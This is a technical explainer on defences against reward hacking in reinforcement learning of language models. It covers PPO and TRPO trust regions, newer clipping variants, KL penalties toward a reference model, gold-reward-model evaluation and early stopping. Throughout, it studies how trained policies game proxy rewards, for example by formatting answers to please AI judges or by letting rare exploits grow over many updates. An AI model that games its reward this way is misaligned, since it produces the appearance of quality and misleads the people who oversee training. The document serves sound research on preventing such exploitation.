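# Trust regions, reference penalties and early stopping as defenses against reward exploitation

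## Proxy rewards and the two policies a constraint can refer to

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring what it does and making high-scoring behavior more likely. Developers of large language models use it late in training, once the model can follow instructions, to improve qualities that are hard to teach by example. When the score doesn't match what the designers want, training can raise it while the quality it is meant to measure stalls or falls. This failure has several names, including reward hacking, overoptimization and reward exploitation. Trust regions, penalties for divergence from a reference model, and early stopping are common defenses that limit how far training moves the model.

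The *policy* is the model being trained. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible response, and it generates text by sampling from that distribution. The *true reward* is the quality the designers want, which training never observes. The *proxy reward* is the number that training maximizes instead. It may come from a learned reward model (a network fitted to human choices between pairs of responses), an AI judge (a language model with grading instructions), or a programmatic verifier such as a set of tests for code. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the reward signal in training from human feedback as "at best a proxy objective".

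*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained models on medical questions, each with a rubric listing criteria for a good answer. An inexpensive AI judge marked each criterion as met or unmet, and the proxy reward was the weighted share of criteria met. Many criteria were generic templates that recurred across questions, such as "well-organized". A policy that opens every answer with a tidy bulleted summary meets that criterion every time, whatever the bullets contain. If a rubric has five equally weighted criteria and two of them concern layout and clarity, neat formatting alone could earn 0.4 out of 1, and formatting is much easier to learn than medicine. The true reward, which is whether the answer would help the person who asked, would not change.

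Judges respond to formatting even when nothing else differs. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) removed one formatting feature at a time, such as bold text, lists or emojis, from responses and had several models choose between the original and edited versions, with 200 pairs for each feature. An unbiased judge would pick each version about half the time, but GPT-4 Turbo picked the version with bold text 89.5% of the time and the version with emojis 86.75% of the time, counting a tie as half a win. In the human preference data they examined, people also favored bold text and lists, though less strongly, so a reward model fitted to human choices can learn the same bias. Some of this may be a real preference, since a list is sometimes easier to read, but it becomes exploitation when formatting increases at the expense of content.

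Papers differ on what counts as reward hacking. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses the term only when the optimized policy ends with a lower true reward than a base policy, such as the model before reinforcement learning. This excludes a run whose true reward rises and then loses half its gain. The later stages of that run are still exploitation in the broader sense, because the proxy reward kept rising for reasons other than quality.

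### The training loop

In each training cycle, the policy generates responses to a batch of prompts and the proxy scores them. The algorithm converts the scores into *advantages*, which measure how much better or worse each response scored than expected. An update then raises the probability of responses with positive advantages and lowers the probability of those with negative advantages. The updated policy generates the responses for the next batch.

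GRPO, the algorithm that Yang and colleagues used, computes each response's advantage by subtracting the mean reward of the group of responses to the same prompt and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose two of eight responses to a medical question have a bulleted summary, and the judge gives those two a reward of 1 and the other six 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so the bulleted responses get an advantage of about +1.7 and the others about −0.6. The update makes bullets more likely, so the next batch contains more of them, and the judge rewards them again.

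Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) point out in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* that an exploit can grow in this way only if the policy already produces it occasionally and the proxy rewards it when it appears. A flaw in the judge does no harm if the policy never produces a response that triggers it. But training runs are long enough for a policy to trigger many flaws. In an experiment in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) used 64 prompts and 8 responses per prompt at each of 600 steps, or about 307,000 scored responses in total.

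The *sampling policy* is the policy that generated the current batch. It has a separate name because training changes the policy while the batch is still in use. PPO, introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017), makes several passes of gradient updates over each batch, so by the later passes the policy in training differs slightly from the sampling policy. After the last pass, the updated policy becomes the new sampling policy and generates the next batch. This happens 600 times in a run of 600 such steps.

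The *reference policy* is a copy of the model that stays frozen throughout training. According to Lambert's *Regularization*, it is usually the instruction-tuned model from which reinforcement learning began, though it can also be an earlier reinforcement learning checkpoint. Papers write the sampling policy as π_old and the reference as π_ref, π_init or π_base. The two are easy to confuse because they are usually the same model at the first step. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) notes that the restraint built into PPO refers to "a recent policy (not the initial policy)". A run can also track its distance from the reference without penalizing it, as most of the experiments in that paper did.

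### Measuring how far a policy has moved

The usual measure of the gap between two distributions P and Q is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · log( P(x) / Q(x) )

KL is the logarithm of the ratio between an outcome's two probabilities, averaged over outcomes drawn from P. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. KL is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

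For a worked case, sort all responses to a prompt into those that open with a bulleted summary and those that do not. Let the reference policy use bullets 10% of the time and the trained policy 50% of the time. Then

KL(trained‖reference) = 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.9) = 0.80 − 0.29 = 0.51 nats.

With the order reversed, the sum is 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.5) + 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.5), or 0.37 nats. Because the two orders give different numbers, KL is not a distance in the strict sense, although practitioners often speak of "KL distance". (Sorting responses into only two kinds also hides detail: the KL over full responses is at least as large as these figures, and usually larger.)

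The order of the two policies in the KL divergence matters in practice. Penalties for leaving the reference normally use KL(trained‖reference), which grows large when the trained policy puts substantial probability on text that the reference would rarely write. It is also convenient to estimate by sampling responses from the policy in training, adding up the log-probabilities of their tokens under each model, and taking the difference, as Lambert's *Lecture 10* explains. PPO and its predecessor TRPO instead put the sampling policy first, as KL(old‖new).

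*Total variation* is simpler. It is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|, and it equals the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event, which is 0.40 in the bullet example. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015), which introduced TRPO, uses the fact that the square of total variation never exceeds KL. A cap of 0.01 nats on KL therefore keeps the probability of every event within 10 percentage points of its old value. However, KL can be very large even when total variation is small.

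The *χ² (chi-squared) divergence* averages squared departures of the probability ratio from 1:

χ²(P‖Q) = Σ Q(x) · ( P(x)/Q(x) − 1 )²

In the bullet example, χ² is 0.1 · (5 − 1)² + 0.9 · (0.56 − 1)², or about 1.8. The squaring makes χ² far more sensitive than KL to outcomes that go from rare to common. The table below applies each measure to four changes in how often a policy shows some pattern.

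| Change in the pattern's probability | Total variation | KL(new‖old), nats | χ²(new‖old) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% to 50% | 0.40 | 0.51 | 1.8 |
| 90% to 91% | 0.01 | 0.0006 | 0.001 |
| 10% to 91% | 0.81 | 1.8 | 7.3 |
| 1 in a million to 1 in 100 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 100 |

The second and third rows show why it matters which policy a constraint refers to. Late in a run, the sampling policy may already open 90% of its answers with bullets, while the reference does so in 10%. An update that raises the rate to 91% moves the policy only 0.0006 nats from the sampling policy but leaves it 1.8 nats from the reference.

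The last row resembles a newly found exploit, a string that the reference almost never produces and that a faulty judge accepts. Total variation barely changes and KL rises modestly, but χ² jumps to about 100. As Laidlaw and colleagues describe it, the KL penalty grows linearly with the log-ratio of the two probabilities, while the χ² penalty grows exponentially.

All of this treats a response as a single choice. An agent that acts many times in a row also changes the situations it will face later, and a comparison of its choices one situation at a time can miss that. The *occupancy measure* captures it by recording how often a policy visits each state s and takes each action a there:

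μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) · E[ Σ_t γ^t · 1{s_t = s and a_t = a} ]

Here t counts time steps, the indicator 1{…} is 1 when the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight. A policy's overall return, suitably normalized, is the average reward over state–action pairs drawn from μ. In a diabetes-care simulator used by Laidlaw and colleagues, a policy that tends to give slightly less insulin than the base policy chooses similar doses in a given state, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range, so the two policies' occupancy measures differ greatly. For a chatbot that gives one reply, the prompt is the only state and the reply the only action, so there is no such difference between comparing actions in a given state and comparing occupancy measures.

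### Measuring exploitation with a gold reward model

To find out when exploitation begins, an experimenter needs to measure the true reward, which training never observes. Using human raters is slow and expensive, because the effects are small and have to be measured many times over a run. Gao and colleagues instead took a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the *gold reward model*, and treated its scores as the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. They then trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels, optimized policies against the proxies, and scored the results with the gold model. The gold model plays roughly the role that human raters play for a real reward model, except that the experimenter can get its scores at any time.

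The method remains in use with larger models. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) pairs a 70-billion-parameter gold model with proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues average two gold models from different families, which agreed with each other on 91% of a set of calibration pairs. They also check the gold models against AI judges from a family unrelated to the policies, and these judges agreed with the gold reward 85% to 86% of the time. For code, the stand-in can be a second set of tests. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) trains against a proxy test harness and keeps a gold test suite out of training.

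Yang and colleagues use a looser version, in which a stronger AI judge (the gold judge) grades the same responses as the training judge (the proxy) every 20 steps. They do not train on the gold judge because it costs 20 times as much and training needs a grade for every response at every step. The gold judge did not label any of the proxy's training data, so part of the gap between the two scores may be ordinary disagreement between graders. Yang and colleagues therefore disregard the size of the gap and look at its direction over time. A constant bias would shift a judge's whole curve up or down, but it could not make the gold score fall while the proxy score rises. Errors in the gold judge that change as the policy changes could produce that pattern, and they concede that the comparison alone does not rule this out.

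No gold model is the true reward. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) describes its gold evaluator as a "learned anchor", not an independent measure of writing quality. In language-model experiments by Laidlaw and colleagues, a policy with enough optimization could exploit even the larger reward model that stood in for the true reward. Gold scores are most credible when the gold model is clearly stronger than the proxy and is not used in the training reward.

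### Three limits on movement

A *per-step trust region* limits how far one update can move the policy from the sampling policy, because a batch of data is reliable only for evaluating policies close to the one that produced it. A *reference penalty*, scaled by a coefficient β (beta), reduces the reward more as the policy diverges further from the reference policy, in the hope that the proxy is most accurate on the kind of text the reference policy produces. *Early stopping* ends training after some number of updates, or at a measured sign of trouble, because the true reward may peak while the proxy reward is still rising.

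Trust regions limit how far the policy moves from the one that collected the last batch, reference penalties limit how far it moves from the original model, and early stopping limits how far it moves over the course of the run. Only two of the three reasons for these limits concern the gap between proxy and true reward. The question is which limits protect the true reward, under what conditions, and when two of them are equivalent.

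## Per-step trust regions

A batch of responses is a poor guide to policies far from the one that produced it. Per-step trust regions address this problem, which would exist even if the reward were perfect.

To reuse old data, the algorithm multiplies each action's advantage by a ratio r, the action's probability under the policy in training divided by its probability under the sampling policy. Large ratios make the result noisy. A response that had a 1-in-1,000 chance under the sampling policy may appear once in a batch and score well by luck. Its ratio can reach 1,000, so an optimizer with no limit can gain more by making that one response certain than from everything else in the batch.

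A language model also chooses its response one token at a time, and early tokens change the context for later ones. Suppose the sampling policy almost never opens a medical answer with a table. The batch then holds few examples of what follows a table, so it is a poor guide to a policy that opens most answers with one.

In the PPO paper, Schulman and colleagues compared training with and without a limit on the ratio on seven simulated robot-control tasks. They scaled scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. With several passes over each batch and no limit, the average score was −0.39, because on one task the trained policy ended up far worse than random. With PPO's limit, the average was 0.82.

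### TRPO's surrogate and its improvement bound

Let J(π) be the expected total discounted reward of a policy π, and let A_old(s, a) be the advantage of action a in state s under the sampling policy. The TRPO paper by Schulman and colleagues starts from an exact identity: J(π) equals J(π_old) plus the advantages of the actions π takes, summed over the states π visits. Those states are unknown until π has run, so TRPO substitutes the states that the sampling policy visited:

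L(π) = J(π_old) + Σ_s ρ_old(s) Σ_a π(a|s) · A_old(s, a)

Here ρ_old(s) is the discounted number of visits to state s. L is the *surrogate objective*. At π = π_old, L and J have the same value and the same slope, so a small enough step that raises L also raises J. The improvement bound shows how small the step has to be:

J(π) ≥ L(π) − C · max_s KL(π_old(·|s) ‖ π(·|s)), with C = 4εγ / (1 − γ)²

Here ε is the largest absolute advantage and γ is the discount factor. The right-hand side equals J(π_old) when the policy does not change, so maximizing it gives a policy whose J is at least J(π_old). Repeating the procedure therefore never lowers J.

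With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, the constant C is 39,600, so a KL of only 0.0001 nats reduces the guaranteed return by about 4. Steps that respected this penalty would be tiny. TRPO instead maximizes L subject to a fixed limit δ on the KL, and it averages the KL over visited states because a separate constraint for every state is impractical. These changes make the method usable, but the strict guarantee no longer applies.

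J is the expected value of whatever reward the algorithm optimizes, so if that reward is a proxy, the theorem guarantees steady progress on the proxy. In the earlier example, bulleted answers had an advantage of +1.7. If bullets slightly lower the true reward, a small step toward them still raises the proxy by roughly the amount the surrogate predicts. The same mathematics applies to the true reward, which falls by roughly the amount that its own, unobserved advantages predict. Smaller steps make both predictions more accurate, so a trust region makes the decline gradual but no less likely.

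### PPO's clipped objective

TRPO solves a constrained problem at every update, which is expensive for large networks. PPO replaces the constraint with a change to the objective. For each sampled action it maximizes

min( r · A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

where clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest end of it. This ε is a setting, often 0.2, and has nothing to do with the ε in TRPO's bound. The table works through the cases, using the advantages from the earlier example of two bulleted responses out of eight.

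| Advantage | Ratio r | Value of the term | Effect on the action's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1.7 | 0.7 | 1.19 | Pushes it up |
| +1.7 | 1.1 | 1.87 | Pushes it up |
| +1.7 | 1.5 | 2.04, as if r were 1.2 | None |
| −0.6 | 0.5 | −0.48, as if r were 0.8 | None |
| −0.6 | 0.9 | −0.54 | Pushes it down |
| −0.6 | 1.5 | −0.90 | Pushes it down |

When the advantage is positive, the objective increases as the action becomes more likely, until the ratio reaches 1.2, and is flat beyond that. When the advantage is negative, the objective increases as the action becomes less likely, until the ratio reaches 0.8. Clipping never removes the incentive to undo a change in the wrong direction, so if the probability of a bad action has risen by half, as in the last row, the full penalty applies.

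The PPO paper also tested a per-step KL penalty, which subtracts a multiple of KL(π_old‖π) from the surrogate. The adaptive version halves the coefficient after an update if the measured KL is less than the target divided by 1.5, and doubles it if the KL is more than 1.5 times the target. The best adaptive version scored 0.74 on the robot tasks and the best fixed coefficient scored 0.72, both below clipping. Papers often write this coefficient as β, like the coefficient of the reference penalty, but the per-step penalty does not involve the reference policy.

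### Small steps and total drift

A limit on each step does not limit the total distance from the starting policy, because the sampling policy moves. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses Pinsker's inequality, which states that the square of total variation is at most half the KL. This is a sharper version of the link between the two in the TRPO paper. With a limit of 0.01 nats per update, each update can therefore move the policy by at most √0.005, or about 0.071, in total variation. By the triangle inequality, the policy is at most 0.071n from its starting point after n updates. This bound is 0.99 after 14 updates and 1.06 after 15. Total variation can never exceed 1, so the bound rules nothing out for almost all of a 600-update run.

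This sum is a worst case, since updates in random directions would partly cancel, but updates toward an exploit add up because the proxy rewards it every time it appears. Suppose an exploit starts with a probability of 0.1% and each update multiplies that probability by 1.2, the ratio at which PPO's clipping takes effect. The probability is 0.6% after 10 updates, 3.8% after 20 and 24% after 30, and it exceeds 50% after 35. Adding a KL limit of 0.01 nats would make little difference, because each of the first 33 updates stays below it. Used alone, that limit would allow even faster growth, because a large relative change in the probability of a rare event adds little to the KL. The first update could raise the exploit's probability from 0.1% to about 1.35%, and 11 updates could raise it above 50%.

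Actual growth could be slower than this, because a batch of 512 responses has only about a 40% chance of containing an exploit with probability 0.001, and a batch without the exploit does not reinforce it. Growth could also be faster, because language-model training usually clips the ratio of each token separately. If an exploit depends on ten tokens and each becomes 1.2 times as likely, the whole sequence becomes 6.2 times as likely in one update.

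A limit on the size of each step bounds total drift if the number of steps is also limited. Under some conditions, the two limits together act like a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, as the section on early stopping explains.

### Why clipping does not enforce a trust region

*Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes PPO's clipping in the usual way, as an approximation to a trust region that avoids TRPO's heavier computation. The approximation is loose. *A Unified Framework for Rethinking Policy Divergence Measures in GRPO* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) classifies TRPO as having a trust-region constraint and PPO and GRPO as lacking one.

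Clipping removes a token's gradient but doesn't push the policy back. Because all tokens share the same network weights, updates meant for other tokens can still move a clipped token's probability further outside the clipping range. Clipping also doesn't limit the first gradient step, however large, if the policy in training starts out identical to the sampling policy, because every ratio is then 1.

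The ratio is also a poor measure of how far a distribution has moved. Total variation equals half the average of |r − 1| over tokens drawn from the sampling policy, but PPO uses |r − 1| for a single sampled token. Qi and colleagues compare two changes in a token's probability. An increase from 0.0001 to 0.01 moves only 1% of the probability, but its ratio is 100, so PPO blocks further increases. A decrease from 0.99 to 0.80 moves 19%, but its ratio of 0.81 is inside the usual clipping range.

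Modern training systems add another gap because developers usually generate responses with one program, built for speed, and compute gradients with another. Even when the weights are identical, rounding differences make the two programs assign slightly different probabilities. The gap can be large in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many subnetworks, because a rounding difference can change which subnetworks are used. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a token to which one program assigns a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.001. If the training program assigns the higher probability, the ratio is 900. If the advantage is also negative, PPO does not clip the penalty, as in the last row of the table, and one numerical error can dominate the gradient.

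Long responses weaken the theoretical guarantee as well. For rewards between 0 and 1, the classical bound on the surrogate's error is T(T − 1)·δ, where T is the number of tokens and δ is the largest KL at any token. With 4,096 tokens and a δ of only 0.0001 nats, the bound is 1,677, which guarantees nothing because the largest possible reward is 1.

### Repairs from 2025 and 2026

DPPO (Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization), from Qi and colleagues, keeps PPO's structure but changes the test for blocking an update. It blocks an update when the sampled token's probability has already moved in the direction the update would push it and the divergence at that position exceeds a threshold. The vocabulary is too large to calculate the divergence exactly, so the simplest version uses the absolute change in the sampled token's probability, with a threshold of 0.15 or 0.2.

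Qi and colleagues tested stability by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it was known to be able to solve, so a stable method should approach 100% accuracy. Methods with no trust region collapsed even at a very low learning rate, while DPPO came close to 100%. DPPO also collapsed when they measured change from the old policy's probabilities as recomputed by the training program, which many systems do. The instability came from at most 0.5% of updates, which lowered the probability of a token in a low-scoring response by more than 0.5. Blocking only these updates stabilized an otherwise unrestricted method.

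*Predictive Divergence Masks for LLM RL* (Zhou, Yao et al., 2026) refines the other half of the test, which checks whether an update moves the policy away from the sampling policy. PPO and DPPO check this using only the sampled token, but raising one token's probability lowers the probability of the rest. Suppose the sampled token's probability has risen from 0.10 to 0.11, while another token's has risen from 0.60 to 0.80. Raising the sampled token's probability further lowers the other's, which brings the whole distribution closer to the sampling policy. The new test calculates whether the next step would increase the KL divergence, so it allows this update, which DPPO could block.

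Trust Region Masking discards a whole response if the KL at any of its tokens exceeds a limit. The reasoning is that one badly mismatched token makes everything after it unreliable as evidence. In training runs on mathematics with an 8-billion-parameter model, PPO's clipping widened the gap between the two programs' probabilities, while masking kept it small and accuracy kept improving. Li and colleagues also derive tighter error bounds, the best of which is 4.1 in an example with 4,096 tokens, down from 1,677 but still more than four times the largest possible reward. The bound requires every context the policy could reach to satisfy the limit, in which case, they note, the mask has nothing to remove. They recommend the mask as a diagnostic and as protection against destructive gradients. Its drawback is that it discards longer responses more often, because they have more chances to exceed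 the limit.

Another approach keeps the clipping but lets the range depend on the token's probability. *BandPO* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) computes the largest and smallest ratio that a token could have while the whole distribution stays within a chosen divergence of the sampling policy. Under a total variation limit δ, a token with probability p may have a ratio of up to 1 + δ/p. The experiments mostly used a KL limit of 0.05 nats. On competition mathematics, average accuracy across four models was 2.4 to 4.4 percentage points higher than with ordinary clipping, and on the smallest model, training with ordinary clipping collapsed around step 340. BandPO also kept the policy's choices more varied. Wu and colleagues make a milder change. They limit r − 1 − log r, a one-sample estimate of KL in which r is the token's ratio. This amounts to clipping with a range that extends further above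 1 than below it. If the lower end is 0.80, the upper end is 1.23.

Unlike clipping, a smooth penalty pushes the probability ratio r back when it moves too far from 1. *Simple Policy Optimization* (2024) subtracts (|A|/2ε)·(r − 1)² from r·A. The result peaks where PPO would clip, at 1 + ε or 1 − ε, and the gradient reverses past the peak. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) multiplies that penalty by the token's probability under the sampling policy, which moves the peak to a fixed absolute change in probability, δ. This method matched or beat the best alternative in six training settings. Training with no limit did well in some settings but lost accuracy in three, including one where accuracy fell from 25% to 17%.

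It is less clear that a boundary explains these gains. Yao and colleagues set the threshold to 12.5, but a probability cannot change by more than 1, so the penalty in their printed formula would alter each gradient by at most 8% and never reverse it. Unless the code scales the threshold differently, the gains come from a much gentler effect than a boundary.

The new limits treat rare tokens very differently from PPO's limit. The table shows how much one update can change a token's probability before each method stops driving it further.

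| Method | From 0.001, upward | From 0.99, downward |
|---|---|---|
| PPO clipping, ε = 0.2 | 0.0012 | 0.79 |
| BandPO, KL limit of 0.05 | 0.054 | 0.92 |
| DPPO, probability change of 0.15 | 0.151 | 0.84 |

BandPO and DPPO are stricter than PPO with common tokens and far more permissive with rare ones. This is deliberate for mathematics, because Qi and colleagues found that the tokens clipped most often included numbers, symbols and words such as "Wait" and "Since", which matter for reasoning. But a newly discovered exploit is also a rare choice with a high advantage. A one-token exploit that needs 35 updates to exceed a probability of one half under PPO's clipping could do so in four under DPPO's limit. These figures describe the fastest growth the limits allow, and most real steps are much smaller because learning rates are low.

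### Evidence on exploitation

The main results in these papers concern training stability and accuracy on mathematics competitions. Competition problems are a good test of stability but a poor test of exploitation, because the training reward, a correct final answer, is almost the same as the test score. An exploit is therefore unlikely to raise one without the other.

The exception is a set of experiments in which Qi and colleagues trained two chat models, with 9 billion and 4 billion parameters, against a learned reward model. DPPO raised the proxy reward faster than GRPO with both. In one run with the smaller model, DPPO reached a reward of 51 at step 150, compared with 37 for GRPO, and 70 at step 450, compared with 45. They also tested that model on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which an AI judge compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model. At step 150, DPPO's win rate,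 adjusted for answer length, was 80.9%, compared with 77.1% for GRPO and 59.4% before training. Later checkpoints had higher rewards but lower AlpacaEval scores. Qi and colleagues attribute this to reward hacking, so they reported the step-150 checkpoint. The better trust region did not prevent exploitation, and stopping early preserved the gain. They give no benchmark scores for the later checkpoints, so it is unknown how large the decline was or whether DPPO exploited the reward model more than GRPO did at the same level of reward.

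Per-step limits still help against exploitation indirectly. They prevent some sudden collapses, which would ruin a run and make it hard to tell a bad reward from a bad update. They also slow the spread of an exploit, which gives developers time to notice it. Yang and colleagues ran their gold judge every 20 steps. If an exploit starts at a probability of 0.001 and grows by a factor of 1.2 per update, it would appear in about 4% of responses at a check after 20 updates, while most of the policy's behavior is still intact and an earlier checkpoint is available. An exploit that grew from negligible to dominant in four updates could do so between two checks.

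## Penalties for divergence from a fixed reference

Unlike a per-step limit, a reference penalty compares every policy in the run with the same frozen model. For a prompt x, the algorithm maximizes

J(π) = E_{y∼π}[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x) )

where r is the proxy reward. In practice, the algorithm can subtract β · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) from the reward of each sampled response y. With β = 0.1, a response that is now 20 times as likely as it was under the reference loses 0.3 points of reward.

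### The optimal policy

The best policy for this objective has a closed form, which Lambert derives in a few lines:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. To see why π* is the best policy, solve this equation for the reward, which gives r = β · log(π*/π_ref) + β · log Z. Put that into the objective, and π_ref cancels:

J(π) = β · log Z(x) − β · KL( π ‖ π* )

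The first term does not depend on π, and the KL is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the unique optimum. In a lecture, Lambert calls π* the "reward-tilted reference", meaning the reference with each response's probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and then rescaled.

In the earlier example of medical questions, neat formatting could add 0.4 to an answer's rubric score. Suppose the reference uses bullets in 10% of its answers, and bulleted answers score exactly 0.4 more than all others. The optimal policy then depends on β as follows.

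| β | Answers with bullets | KL from the reference, nats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 0.009 |
| 0.2 | 45% | 0.41 |
| 0.1 | 86% | 1.6 |
| 0.05 | 99.7% | 2.3 |

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that without a penalty, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring responses. This happens even if the reward is perfect, so they treat it as a separate problem from a bad reward. The penalty solves this problem. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) includes a proof that, with the penalty, if the reference gives every response some probability, the optimal policy does too, for exploits as well as good answers.

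### The Bayesian and Lagrangian readings

The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule. Korbak and colleagues interpret the reference as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence, and π* as the posterior. At β = 0.1, a reward lead of 0.4 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of e⁴, or about 55, which turns prior odds of 1 to 9 for bullets into posterior odds of about 6 to 1. With a smaller β, the same lead is stronger evidence.

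The quality of the update depends on what the evidence is about. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) count reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, like prompting, as a way to condition a pretrained model. They stress that developers can condition such a model only on observations. For example, a developer can ask for a world in which a camera shows a diamond in a vault, but not for one in which the diamond is really there. A high proxy reward is also only an observation. If a judge likes bullets for reasons unrelated to medicine, a correct Bayesian update still raises their share to 86%.

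The formula also gives the policy that maximizes the proxy reward under a hard limit on divergence, KL(π‖π_ref) ≤ Δ. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) proves that the unique solution is the reference tilted by exp(α·r), with α chosen so that the KL equals Δ. This is the penalized optimum with β = 1/α. In the table, a limit of 0.41 nats gives the same policy as β = 0.2. The coefficient β is the Lagrange multiplier for the constraint, so near the optimum, each extra nat of divergence adds about β to the proxy reward.

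Rescaling the reward changes the resulting policy under a fixed penalty coefficient β, but not under a fixed divergence budget. If a developer doubles every score and keeps β the same, that has the same effect as halving β, so the policy can move further from the reference.

The same paper shows that the choice of algorithm matters little once a method is efficient. Any policy that stays within the budget and comes within ε of the best achievable reward has a KL of at most ε/β from the optimum. At β = 0.1, a policy that falls short by 0.01 is within 0.1 nats of π*, so it has nearly the same exploits. Best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses from the reference and keeps the one with the highest reward, can come close without any training. Under simplifying assumptions (independent tokens and a reward that adds up over them), it approaches the optimum for a budget of log N as responses get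 longer. A budget of 10 nats therefore corresponds very roughly to picking the best of 22,000 responses, which is strong selection on an imperfect reward.

### Origins in language-model fine-tuning

The penalty comes from KL control, a branch of control theory in which an agent maximizes reward but is penalized for deviating from a prior policy. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, applied it to neural networks that generate melodies and molecules. They trained a network to predict the next note in a melody, froze a copy of it, and then used reinforcement learning to teach the network rules of music theory while penalizing divergence from the copy. They added the penalty partly because hand-written rewards often "cannot be fully trusted". An earlier method, Ψ-learning, used the policy from the previous iteration as its prior, so it restrained each step, much as a trust region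 does. Using a frozen model as the prior instead restrains how far the policy drifts over the whole run.

Jaques and colleagues also tried a simpler version that adds the reference's log-probability to the reward without subtracting the policy's own. Its optimum is a single best sequence, because nothing in the objective rewards variety.

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues applied the penalty to the 774-million-parameter GPT-2, using a reward model fitted to human choices. They wanted it to keep the outputs varied and to keep the policy where the reward model is valid. They also relied on it to keep the text coherent and on topic in tasks where people judged only style. Without the penalty, a policy trained for positive sentiment wrote strings such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily".

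Runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at very different distances from the reference. For some experiments, Ziegler and colleagues therefore used the budget form, setting a target KL of 10 nats for positive sentiment and 6 for vivid description and letting a controller adjust β. The controller raises β when the measured KL is above the target and lowers it when below, by at most 2% at a time.

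### What the optimum implies for exploits

Dividing the formula for one response by the formula for another cancels Z and leaves the odds between them:

π*(y₁)/π*(y₂) = π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂) · exp( (r₁ − r₂)/β )

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) use this equation in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* to predict when one response overtakes another. In one simulation, the first response had a reference probability of about 1.7% and a reward of 0.75, while the second had a probability of about 0.26% and a reward of 1. According to the equation, the second should overtake the first when β falls below about 0.132. The trained policy matched this prediction, preferring the first response at β = 0.15 and the second at β = 0.10.

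Suppose the reference produces an exploit with probability 0.001 and all other responses have equal scores. The reference odds are 1 to 999, so the exploit makes up half of all responses once exp(lead/β) reaches 999, at a lead of 6.9β. Its share rises abruptly, from 13% at a lead of 5β to 89% at 9β. The next table gives the lead that exploits of different rarity need to reach half of all responses.

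| Exploit's probability under the reference | Lead needed | At β = 0.1 | At β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 2.2β | 0.22 | 0.022 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6.9β | 0.69 | 0.069 |
| 1 in a million | 13.8β | 1.4 | 0.14 |
| 1 in a trillion | 27.6β | 2.8 | 0.28 |

An exploit a billion times rarer than a 1-in-1,000 exploit needs only four times the reward lead to make up half of the policy's outputs. If rewards run from 0 to 1, the two rarest exploits in the table below cannot reach half at β = 0.1, however badly the judge errs, but any of them can at β = 0.01. GX-Chen and colleagues describe β = 0.001 as a common setting. At that value, the 1-in-1,000 exploit reaches half with a lead of only 0.007, and a lead of 0.1 multiplies a response's odds by more than 10⁴³.

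The relevant probability is the chance that the reference produces any answer that uses the exploit. Any particular 500-word answer is extremely unlikely under the reference, but if the exploit is to open with a bulleted summary, a tenth of the reference's answers may already do so.

#### Equal rewards

When two responses have the same reward, the exponential equals 1 and their relative odds are the same as under the reference. GX-Chen and colleagues emphasize that this holds for every β, and also when the penalty uses the opposite KL direction. They are concerned with diversity, because a correct but unusual solution never becomes more likely relative to a correct and common one. The same property limits what the penalty can do about exploits.

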